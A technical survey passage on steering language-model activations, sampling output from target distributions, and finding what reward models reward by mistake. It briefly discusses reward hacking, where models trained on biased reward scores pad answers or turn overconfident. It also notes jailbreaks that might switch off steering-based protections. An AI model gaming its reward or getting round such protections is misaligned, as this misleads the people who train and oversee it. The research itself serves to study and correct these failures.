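The edits achieved over 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But tracing also added at most about 3 percentage points to the variation explained for other editing methods and goals. One of its largest contributions came when the edit imitated tracing by using the same noisy prompt and aiming to restore the true answer.

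This does not contradict the GCM results, because the interventions and targets differ. GCM scores a head by patching its activation and then steers that same activation, so the scoring closely resembles the steering. Hase and colleagues restored activations to find a fact but changed weights to replace it. Each layer adds to a running total, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues also looked for the best layer for each fact, whereas GCM selects heads that influence a general behaviour across many prompts.

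How much the site matters also depends on how powerful the edit is. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a model with 1,024 heads more truthful. With difference-of-means vectors, 16 heads chosen by probes worked much better than 16 random ones. They then trained the edits to favour true answers over false ones, and random heads often did as well as the chosen heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing just that head worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, although none of the five had high probe accuracy.

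The GCM experiments fit this pattern. At least one version of GCM significantly outperformed a baseline in 94% of the comparisons that used difference-of-means vectors, but in only 44% of those that used trained edits. A developer who uses a simple vector therefore has more reason to search for a good site than one who trains the edit. The choice of site can also matter more than fine adjustments to the strength. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that choosing activations at random lowered accuracy on commonsense and maths questions by 4.9 points, while using one strength for all the chosen activations lowered it by 0.9.

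### Reading a dose-response curve

To choose the strength, a developer can measure the behaviour and the quality of the text at several strengths, much as a drug trial compares doses. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Strength | Answers that show the trait | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 100% |
| 1 | 12% | 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 96% |
| 3 | 88% | 91% |
| 4 | 98% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 20% |

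Between strengths 1 and 3, the trait's frequency rises roughly linearly, by 38 percentage points per unit of strength. The effect then saturates, and moving from 3 to 4 adds only 10 points while lowering coherence by 7. At 8, most of the text is incoherent and the trait becomes less common.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derived curves like these for a simplified model and tested them on eleven language models. The probability of the trait mostly followed an S-shaped curve, as it would if each unit of steering strength added a constant amount to its log odds. In some cases the probability stopped following this curve because the model started to produce punctuation instead of words related to the trait.

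Quality here means how well the steered model predicts ordinary web text. When steering is weak, the loss in quality grows with the square of the steering strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the loss. This happens because training has already brought the prediction error close to a minimum, where small changes have little effect.

At very high strengths, the prompt has almost no effect on the output, because the model rescales its activations before using them. If αv is much larger than h, almost nothing of h remains after rescaling. When the team steered towards joy at a strength of 200, the most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also reports that uniform steering reduced coherence at higher strengths in a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B.

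Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates. The developer then picks the strength below that point that produces the most of the trait while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. With a limit of 10% incoherent answers, the developer would choose a strength of 3 from the table.

The curve is an average over prompts, so it can rise smoothly even if the model's behavior on each prompt switches abruptly at a different strength. Strengths are also hard to compare between papers, since doubling the length of v has the same effect as doubling α.

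### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting is a simpler way to change a model's behavior than steering its activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning by testing how well each method could get a model to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. The test covered 500 concepts. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: inclusion of the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. For each concept, the team used five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others to test it.

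The table gives scores for two of Google's Gemma models, with the single-layer methods applied at layer 20. The first row comes from later work.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| A-PSR, steering that imitates a prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning that learns edits to activations | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning with a few added weights | 0.641 | 0.602 |
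| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

AxBench also shows that a direction can be good for detecting a concept but poor for steering. Probes and the difference of means both scored 0.94 at detecting concepts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When used as steering vectors, the probe directions averaged only 0.10, compared with 0.24 for the difference of means.

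Later work improved on these results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select sparse autoencoder features and came close to LoRA's score. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained the interventions in a new way and substantially narrowed the gap to prompting. When used to suppress a concept, these interventions also withstood jailbreaks that got past prompting-based suppression.

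In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes a model's activations greatly at some tokens and almost not at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They then developed A-PSR, which steers at every layer and learns how strongly to steer each token from that token's activations. A-PSR beat prompting on AxBench, but its answers were noticeably less relevant on the smaller model.

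That advantage depends on which side effects count. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and combined eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, maths, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation-steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. The combined measure weights all eleven equally, so a developer who cares mostly about one could reach a different conclusion. The Gemma models date from 2024, and the ranking may differ for current models.

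Developers can also combine prompting with steering. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of formatting instructions, Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of the instructions with a prompt alone and 93.1% when they added single-layer steering, with almost no loss of coherence. Some other models became less coherent with the combination.

### New kinds of prompt

A vector can fail on new prompts because it captured something other than the intended trait. In the sycophancy experiment, the paired prompts were "I love this haiku" and "I hate this haiku". A sycophantic model criticises the poem in the second case because the user dislikes it. The vector may make the model act as if the user disliked the poem, without making it less sycophantic. This could explain the low success on the new dataset, which tests whether a model goes along with opinions stated by experts.

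Side effects can also grow on new prompts even when the intended effect carries over. Yang and colleagues built vectors from English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller Gemma model, the difference-of-means vector added about as much of the concept as in English (0.31 points out of 2), but the fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58 points. Of the 13 methods compared, including prompting and fine-tuning, 11 lost more relevance than in English and nine lost more fluency.

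*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a way to weaken steering, or switch it off, when a prompt's activations are unlike those of the contrasting examples. This can prevent damage on unfamiliar prompts, but the model then behaves as it would without steering. If the steering was meant to stop harmful answers, an unusual jailbreak could switch off the protection.

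If steering raises refusals from 4% to 90% on 300 held-out English requests and the answers stay coherent, the developer has found a way to control refusals in that model, at that site and strength, for that kind of request. The result does not show that refusal is normally determined at that site, since Wang and Veitch could control truthfulness equally well from five different heads.

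## Controlling output by sampling from a target distribution

A developer who steers a model's activations has to run the model to see which answers it produces. Alternatively, the developer can first decide how probable each answer should be, then find a way to sample answers with those probabilities.

### The original model as the prior

The target distribution is

π*(x) = π₀(x) φ(x) / Z,

where π₀(x) is the original model's probability of the complete answer x, φ(x) is a score of zero or more, and Z is the sum of π₀(x)φ(x) over all possible answers. This is Bayes' rule with the model as the prior and the score as the likelihood. For a strict rule, φ is 1 if the answer obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier example of a ban on phone numbers, Z was 50%, the probability that the original model obeys the rule. The two permitted answers kept their ratio of 3 to 2, so the target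 departs from the original model no more than the rule requires.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that treating control as sampling from a target distribution separates the choice of target from the choice of method for reaching it. A better sampler brings the output closer to the target, but it can't correct a badly chosen target or errors in the score.

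### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences gives each answer x a reward r(x). If developers trained only for the highest average reward, the best possible model would give the top-scoring answer every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximise

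Σ π(x) r(x) − β KL(π, π₀),

where π is the new model's distribution and KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x)). Putting both terms under one sum gives

−β Σ π(x) ln[π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))].

Let Z be the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all answers, and let π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. The objective is then

β ln Z − β KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the posterior for the likelihood exp(r(x)/β).

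Here is an example with three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Original probability | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.912 |

One more point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 55 at β = 0.25. At β = 1, a model that always gave answer C would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of ln(1/0.05), or 3.0, for a total of −1.0. The original model's total is 0.35, and the target's is 0.56.

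Training only approximates this target, because there may be no setting of the weights that produces it exactly. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account gives little guidance on how to choose the training settings. It also does not explain why average reward tends to rise in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, a pattern other researchers had found.

### Rejection and best-of-n

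Sampling methods don't change the model's weights, so a developer can change the rule from one request to the next. The simplest method, rejection sampling, draws an answer from the original model, keeps it if it satisfies the rule, and otherwise discards it and draws again. Every accepted answer is an exact draw from the target distribution. If Z is the probability that an answer from the original model satisfies the rule, the average number of draws per accepted answer is 1/Z. This is 2 for the phone-number rule but 100,000 for a rule that only one in 100,000 answers satisfies.

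Rejection sampling also works with rewards if the software keeps each answer with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the example above, this takes about 4 draws per accepted answer at β = 1 and 18 at β = 0.25. However, the developer may not know the highest reward a reward model could give. If the developer's guess is too low, the samples are no longer exact, and if it is too high, the method wastes draws.

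In best-of-n sampling, the software draws n answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each answer when no two rewards are equal:

P(reward ≤ r(x))ⁿ − P(reward < r(x))ⁿ,

where both probabilities refer to a single draw from the original model. For answers A, B and C, the best of 4 gives 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19. The best of 48 gives 0.00, 0.09 and 0.91, which is close to the target at β = 0.25. The resemblance is a coincidence, because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. If C's reward were 200 instead of 2, the posterior would put nearly all its probability on C, but best-of-n would behave exactly as before.

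Many papers use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. In the example, the formula gives 2.9 for n = 48, while the true value is 2.6. The true value cannot exceed ln 20, or 3.0, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice, as with long texts.

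Best-of-n is a strong choice when there is enough compute to generate n complete answers. Its answer scores higher than a single answer from the original model up to n/(n + 1) of the time, or up to 80% for n = 4. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), no other method with the same KL divergence from the original model could raise that win rate by as much as one percentage point.

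### Why filtering each token gives the wrong distribution

Software often enforces a rule by blocking, at each step, every token that would break it. Suppose a model begins a message with "Call me on" 90% of the time and "Email me" 10% of the time. After "Call me on", it writes a phone number 99% of the time and "Monday" 1% of the time. It never writes a phone number after "Email me".

If the rule forbids phone numbers, the permitted messages are "Call me on Monday", with an original probability of 0.9%, and "Email me", with 10%. The target therefore gives them 8% and 92%. A token filter allows "Call me on" and blocks only the phone number that could follow, so 90% of its messages are "Call me on Monday". Every message obeys the rule, but the proportions are far from the target because the filter rescales the probabilities one token at a time, without accounting for how rarely "Call me on"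 leads to a permitted message.

Importance weights correct this. Each message's weight is the product of the shares of probability that the filter left at each step. The weight is 0.01 for "Call me on Monday" and 1 for "Email me". Multiplying how often the filter produces each message by its weight gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which are in the right ratio.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

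Weighting complete texts wastes effort on texts that went wrong early. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed weighting them while the model is still writing. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps several partial texts, called particles, and repeats three steps. In the version that Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, they are:

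1. Extend each particle by a token or a line, using a token filter for rules that are quick to check.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by the share of probability the filter left, and by the change in its score on any slower check, such as running the code.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, allowing repeats, and make the weights equal again.

The third step, resampling, drops unpromising texts and copies promising ones. To avoid needless copying, the software resamples only when the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falls below a threshold, where w is the weight of each text. For ten texts, the effective sample size is 10 if the weights are equal, but 1.2 if one text has 91% of the weight and the other nine have 1% each. In the second case, the software is relying almost entirely on one text.

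With ten particles in the message example, on average nine start with "Call me on" and one with "Email me". After the next step, each "Call me on" particle has weight 0.01 and the "Email me" particle has weight 1, so resampling gives about nine of the ten places to "Email me". But in 35% of runs, no particle starts with "Email me", and all ten become "Call me on Monday". Averaged over many runs, SMC returns that message 39% of the time, which is much better than the filter's 90% but still far from the correct 8%. With 100 particles, SMC returns it about 9% of the time.

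The samples follow the target exactly only in the limit of infinitely many particles. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the estimate of the normalising constant Z is unbiased with any number of particles, but the estimated distribution is biased with a finite number. The estimate of Z can still be far off in a single run. In the 35% of runs without "Email me", it is 0.01, while the true value is 0.109. All ten weights are equal in those runs, so the effective sample size takes its highest possible value and doesn't reveal the error.

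Loula and colleagues add that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution being sampled. For a strict rule and samples from the original model, that divergence is ln(1/Z), where Z is the probability that the model's output satisfies the rule. The number of samples therefore grows in proportion to 1/Z, as in rejection sampling, and particles help with rare targets only if something guides them before the text is complete.

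### Tests on plans, molecules and code

Loula and colleagues compared seven methods on four tasks. They used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters for the data science task and Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the other three. The methods that weight their samples used ten samples each.

- **Goals:** translate a description of an agent's goal into a formal planning language. The slow check simulates a plan and compares the result with the goal written so far.
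- **Molecules:** write a new molecule similar to 20 examples. The slow check tests whether the partial molecule is valid.
- **Data science:** write a Python program. The slow check runs the finished lines on a test case and looks for errors.
- **Databases:** turn a question into an SQL query. The slow check looks for columns that don't belong to the tables in the query.

The scores below are the share of correct answers, except for molecules, where they measure how drug-like the molecule is on a scale from 0 to 1. The data-science task had no token filter because the model rarely made grammatical mistakes in Python.

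| Method | Goals | Molecules | Data science | Databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Token filter for grammar | 0.09 | 0.19 | – | 0.56 |
| Filter and importance weights | 0.08 | 0.23 | – | 0.60 |
| Filter and slow check | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | 0.58 |
| Filter, weights and resampling | 0.40 | 0.21 | – | 0.60 |
| Filter, weights and slow check | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
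| Full SMC | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

Correcting the filter's distribution with weights helped by only about 0.04 on molecules and databases. Resampling made a large difference on goals and molecules and none on databases. On goals, resampling with the grammar alone did nearly as well as full SMC, so the simulation added little once the program resampled.

In the data-science task, the slow check ran each program on the same test case used to score it, although it tested only for errors, not for the right output. A user without a test case therefore could not expect the same gain over the original model. The fairest comparison for full SMC is with the method that used the same check and weights but did not resample. Full SMC scored 0.06 higher, but the 95% intervals overlap (0.36 to 0.45 for full SMC and 0.31 to 0.39 without resampling).

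SMC also used its samples more efficiently. On molecules, it scored 0.55 with five particles, while the same method without resampling scored 0.39 with 50. Increasing the number of particles from five to 50 raised SMC's score on goals from 0.32 to 0.61, but made no difference on databases. The slow checks took 0.3 to 31 milliseconds per token.

Loula and colleagues also estimated how close each method came to the target distribution, and the methods that came closer generally scored better. They estimated this on only one problem per task, so the evidence for this link is weak. The link is also more likely to hold in these tasks than elsewhere, because checking whether a program crashes is much more reliable than judging whether an answer is kind.

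### Learned look-ahead

Some scores mean little until a text is complete. A classifier can judge whether a story is toxic, but not from "Once upon a time". Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, guide the particles with a twist, a function that estimates the average final score if the original model completes the text from this point. The ideal twist is

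ψ*(beginning) = Σ π₀(rest | beginning) φ(whole text),

summed over all possible continuations. In the message example, it is 0.01 for "Call me on" and 1 for "Email me". Multiplying each opening's probability by its twist gives the correct 8% and 92% immediately, with a single sample. Choosing one token at a time is therefore exact if the twist is perfect.

Zhao and colleagues train a network to estimate the twist, because computing it exactly would require summing over all continuations of a text, which is infeasible. Training raises the twist for the beginnings of texts drawn from the target and lowers it for beginnings drawn from the distribution that the current twist implies. If no texts from the target are available, they train on weighted samples instead. An inaccurate twist makes sampling less efficient, but the final weights use the true score, so the samples still approach the target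 as the number of particles grows.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on a small model that writes simple stories. The target was stories that a classifier considered more than 99% likely to be toxic, and finding one by rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of samples. When the learned twist guided the choice of each token, the samples were nearly exact with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling made no further difference. Safety testers could use the method to find rare harmful outputs, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it could also help people who want to produce them.

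Estimates of ln Z can also show when samples miss part of the target. An ordinary SMC run tends to underestimate ln Z. If the researcher has one exact sample from the target, a second kind of run, which always keeps that sample among its particles, tends to overestimate ln Z. When the averages of the two estimates are close, the sampler's distribution must be close to the target. In the message example, keeping one "Email me" particle would expose the runs that had missed it. However, an exact sample is hardest to get when the target is rare, which is also when the test is most needed.

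The same tools can reveal whether a model trained with reinforcement learning has lost diversity. KL(π, π*) is large when the model π writes texts that are improbable under the target π*, and KL(π*, π) is large when the model leaves out texts that the target includes. On a softer version of the toxic-story task, PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, had a KL(π, π*) of 0.98 and a KL(π*, π) of 1.32. Sampling with the twist had values of 1.11 and 1.07, so it covered more of the target but produced slightly more texts that were improbable under it. On another task, where the models had to fill in missing text and exact samples were available for training, a third method did best. All these models were very small by current standards, and each new score needs its own twist.

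### Markov chains and the power distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use a target that needs no outside reward. They raise the original model's probability of each complete answer to the power α, usually 4, and rescale the results to sum to 1. With α = 4, this is the KL-penalised target with reward ln π₀(x) and β = 1/3. They chose this target because of evidence that reinforcement learning on maths and code mainly makes a model favour answers that were already probable.

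This power distribution differs from sampling at a low temperature, which raises each token's probability to a power separately. Suppose a model opens with X 40% of the time and then always continues the same way. It opens with Y 60% of the time and then chooses equally among three continuations, so each complete answer that starts with Y has a probability of 20%. With α = 2, the power distribution gives X a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and Y a total weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it opens with X 57% of the time. Low-temperature sampling, like the token filter, ignores what comes later, so it gives X a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and Y a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, and opens with X only 31% of the time.

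Karan and Du sample with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a Markov chain method that revises one text repeatedly:

1. Pick a random position in the current text and rewrite everything after it.
2. Calculate [π₀(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [π₀(old)^α × q(new | old)], where q is the probability of proposing one text when starting from the other.
3. Accept the new text if this ratio is at least 1. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio, or keep the old text.
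4. Repeat.

Z appears in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio and cancels, so its value isn't needed. The distribution of the text approaches the target as the number of steps grows, but there is no guarantee after any fixed number. Karan and Du generated answers in blocks of 192 tokens and attempted ten revisions after each block. For maths answers of typical length, this generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

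The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method, here trained on maths problems.

| Method | Maths | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sampling at low temperature takes almost no extra computation and gains 19 points on maths, compared with 25 for power sampling. Power sampling's largest advantage over GRPO was on programming with another model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, where it scored 73% and GRPO scored 13%, but GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21%. Power sampling did preserve more diversity than GRPO, and it solved more maths problems when the models had several attempts at each.

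*Power-SMC* (2026) uses particles to target the same distribution. Its method ran 7 to 40 times faster than the Markov chain and matched or beat its accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

These gains don't show that either method reaches the target. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) ran Power-SMC with 64 particles on a maths problem. The effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling, and the final 64 texts had only six distinct beginnings among them. Raising α from 1.5 to 4 should have clearly changed how probable the answers were, but it barely did. The Markov chain behaved much like a search that accepts only more probable revisions. A version of best-of-n that periodically keeps the most probable partial texts achieved most of the same gains.

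Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the power distribution much more closely. The gains over low-temperature sampling were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. The existing samplers therefore do not closely match the power distribution, which may not be an especially good target.

Results on harder problems give further reason for doubt. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of the Markov chain with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, an American maths competition. On 30 problems from 2025, the model solved 13.8% with the chain and 13.3% when it took the most probable token each time. On 90 earlier problems, the figures were 10.0% and 11.1%. With the chain, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. Repetitive text can be highly probable, so a method that favours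 probable text may produce more of it.

Other recent work tries to make the chain explore better. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, attribute the slow progress to starting revisions at random positions, even though the alternatives differ mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain. They start revisions near those points. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) describes a second chain with a lower α, which moves more freely and occasionally swaps texts with the main one. Better exploration could bring the samples closer to the power distribution, but Talwar and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that this alone may not produce more correct answers.

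## Finding what a reward model rewards by mistake

If a reward model gives points for something irrelevant, such as length, training on its scores will produce longer answers. Developers therefore need to know which properties of an answer raise its score.

### How length gets into the score

To train a reward model, developers ask people (annotators) to compare two answers to the same prompt. The usual statistical model, Bradley–Terry, assumes that

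P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score. The difference between two scores is therefore the log odds that an annotator prefers one answer to the other.

In 1,000 invented comparisons between a longer and a shorter answer, the annotators care only about accuracy and choose the more accurate answer 90% of the time.

| More accurate answer | Comparisons | Annotator prefers the longer answer |
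|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 600 | 540 (90%) |
| Neither | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| The shorter one | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 660 (66%) |

A reward model that detected accuracy perfectly would give length no weight, while one that couldn't detect accuracy at all would score the longer answer higher by ln(0.66/0.34), or 0.66 points. Real reward models detect accuracy imperfectly, so length still helps predict the part of accuracy they miss.

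The shortcut works until a language model trains on the score, because the model can write longer answers without making them more accurate. In the target distribution from the previous section, with β = 0.1, giving the longer of two equally accurate answers an extra 0.66 points multiplies its odds by more than 700.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which preferences depended only on content, yet an ordinary regression gave length a weight of about 0.53. Double machine learning brought the weight close to zero by subtracting whatever length could predict. That was correct in the simulation, but a real answer may be better because it is longer, for instance if it includes a necessary step, and the same correction would remove the credit for including that step.

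The user's objective can also be a confounder, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) discuss in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. If the people who ask about code happen to like detail, a reward model may learn to reward detail in answers about code, whoever is asking.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) precisely defines a property developers want in a reward model, called counterfactual invariance. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to length if changing an answer's length, while keeping everything length does not influence the same, would not change its score. Researchers can only approximate what the answer would have been at a different length.

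### Rewriting each answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, estimate the average effect of one attribute on the score by having GPT-4o rewrite answers. Simply comparing the average scores of long and short answers would mix the effect of length with everything that tends to accompany it. But a rewrite also changes more than the researcher asked for. These are the scores of one carelessly typed answer about video games:

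| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, short | 0.1167 |
| Rewritten to be longer | 0.1546 |
| Rewritten again to be shorter | 0.1474 |

GPT-4o tidied the prose in its first rewrite, and the prose stayed tidy when it shortened the text again. Comparing the first two versions gives 0.0379, which combines the effects of length and tidying on the reward. RATE compares the two rewritten versions, which are both tidy, and estimates the effect of length at 0.0072. Across eight randomly chosen answers that Reber and colleagues list, the average estimated effect is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with RATE.

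For an answer y that starts out short, the formula is

R(long rewrite of y) − R(short rewrite of the long rewrite of y).

If an answer starts out long, the researcher shortens it, lengthens the short version again, and subtracts the short version's score from the new long version's score.

The unintended changes cancel on average if two assumptions hold. First, the changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to correct spelling when it lengthens a text as when it shortens one. Second, the changes must have the same effect on the score for long and short texts.

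Reber and colleagues tested RATE on an attribute that should have no effect on the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, the score rose to −5.6 because GPT-4o also corrected the typos. The score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel. As the team added more typos, the other two estimates of the attribute's effect moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

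On several leading reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to remove length bias and other biases from an earlier model. By RATE's estimate, the newer model had improved less than it appeared to and may have begun to penalise complexity.

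The assumption about direction is doubtful for length. GPT-4o may add facts when it lengthens an answer and delete them when it shortens one. If those facts are useful, RATE overstates the effect of length, so they can't explain why its estimates are small. The estimates could be small because GPT-4o adds empty padding, or because its rewrites change the length by less than the typical gap between long and short answers. Even a small effect can matter after training, because optimisation amplifies it. RATE measures only the reward model, and Reber and colleagues leave open how its results relate to the behaviour of a language model trained on the reward model's scores.

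### Training on counterfactual pairs

Rewritten answers can also help train a better reward model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Crome that adds two kinds of pairs to the human comparisons.

For pairs that differ in quality, a language model lists the attributes that should matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to score the better version higher. For pairs that should tie, the method places two answers under an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so differences in length or style should not affect the scores. Developers therefore don't need to list irrelevant features in advance.

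If Δ is the difference between the scores, the loss on a tied pair is

−½[ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)], where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

The table shows results on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. All three reward models start from Gemma-2-9B and compare answers in pairs. RRM is an earlier method that also adds neutral comparisons.

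| Questions | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

When the reward models scored each answer separately, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.0, and Crome did worse than RRM on hard chat.

Crome is more accurate than RRM but only slightly less sensitive to irrelevant features. On a version of the benchmark with paraphrases, added comments and other changes that preserve the meaning, Crome's accuracy fell by 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%. Most of Crome's lead on the altered questions therefore comes from its higher accuracy on the original ones.

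Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. Excluding ties, Crome's pick beat the pick of a reward model with ordinary training in about two thirds of comparisons, both with 4 answers to choose from and with 32. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that quality does not affect irrelevant features, but they give the example of a clearer answer that is also longer.

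Several methods from 2026 choose the training pairs more deliberately. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes how to pick, from a fixed pool, the ties that most reduce reliance on irrelevant features. It builds on work by Moya and colleagues, who trace that reliance to two sources: preferred answers have more of the irrelevant feature on average, and the feature correlates with real quality. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights the existing comparisons instead of adding new ones.

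*RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies a bias, then rewrites the rejected answer to include the biased feature and leaves the preferred answer unchanged. This teaches the reward model that the feature doesn't make a bad answer preferable. But if the feature appears only in rejected answers, the reward model could learn to penalise it. Training on ties, which are pairs of answers labelled equally good, avoids this problem.

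The direction of a bias can also vary with the subject. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models scored longer answers markedly lower in mathematical reasoning. A correction that always subtracts points for length would make this bias worse.

### When one bias replaces another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on a recent reward model's score minus a length penalty. They trained it four times at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

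| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their levels before training, so the penalty caused the changes. Why it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty pushed the language model toward confidence, another feature that the reward model overvalues, because hedging takes words and reward models score answers without it as confident. Some of the harm could also come from the shorter answers themselves, regardless of how the reward model scores confidence.

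Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers can miss this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can give identical results whether a correction works, shifts the bias elsewhere or removes something useful. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because training on the corrected score produces answers different from those in the set.

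They also retested a published correction for length bias. Across all prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four leading reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. The within-prompt result matters more because training compares answers to the same prompt.

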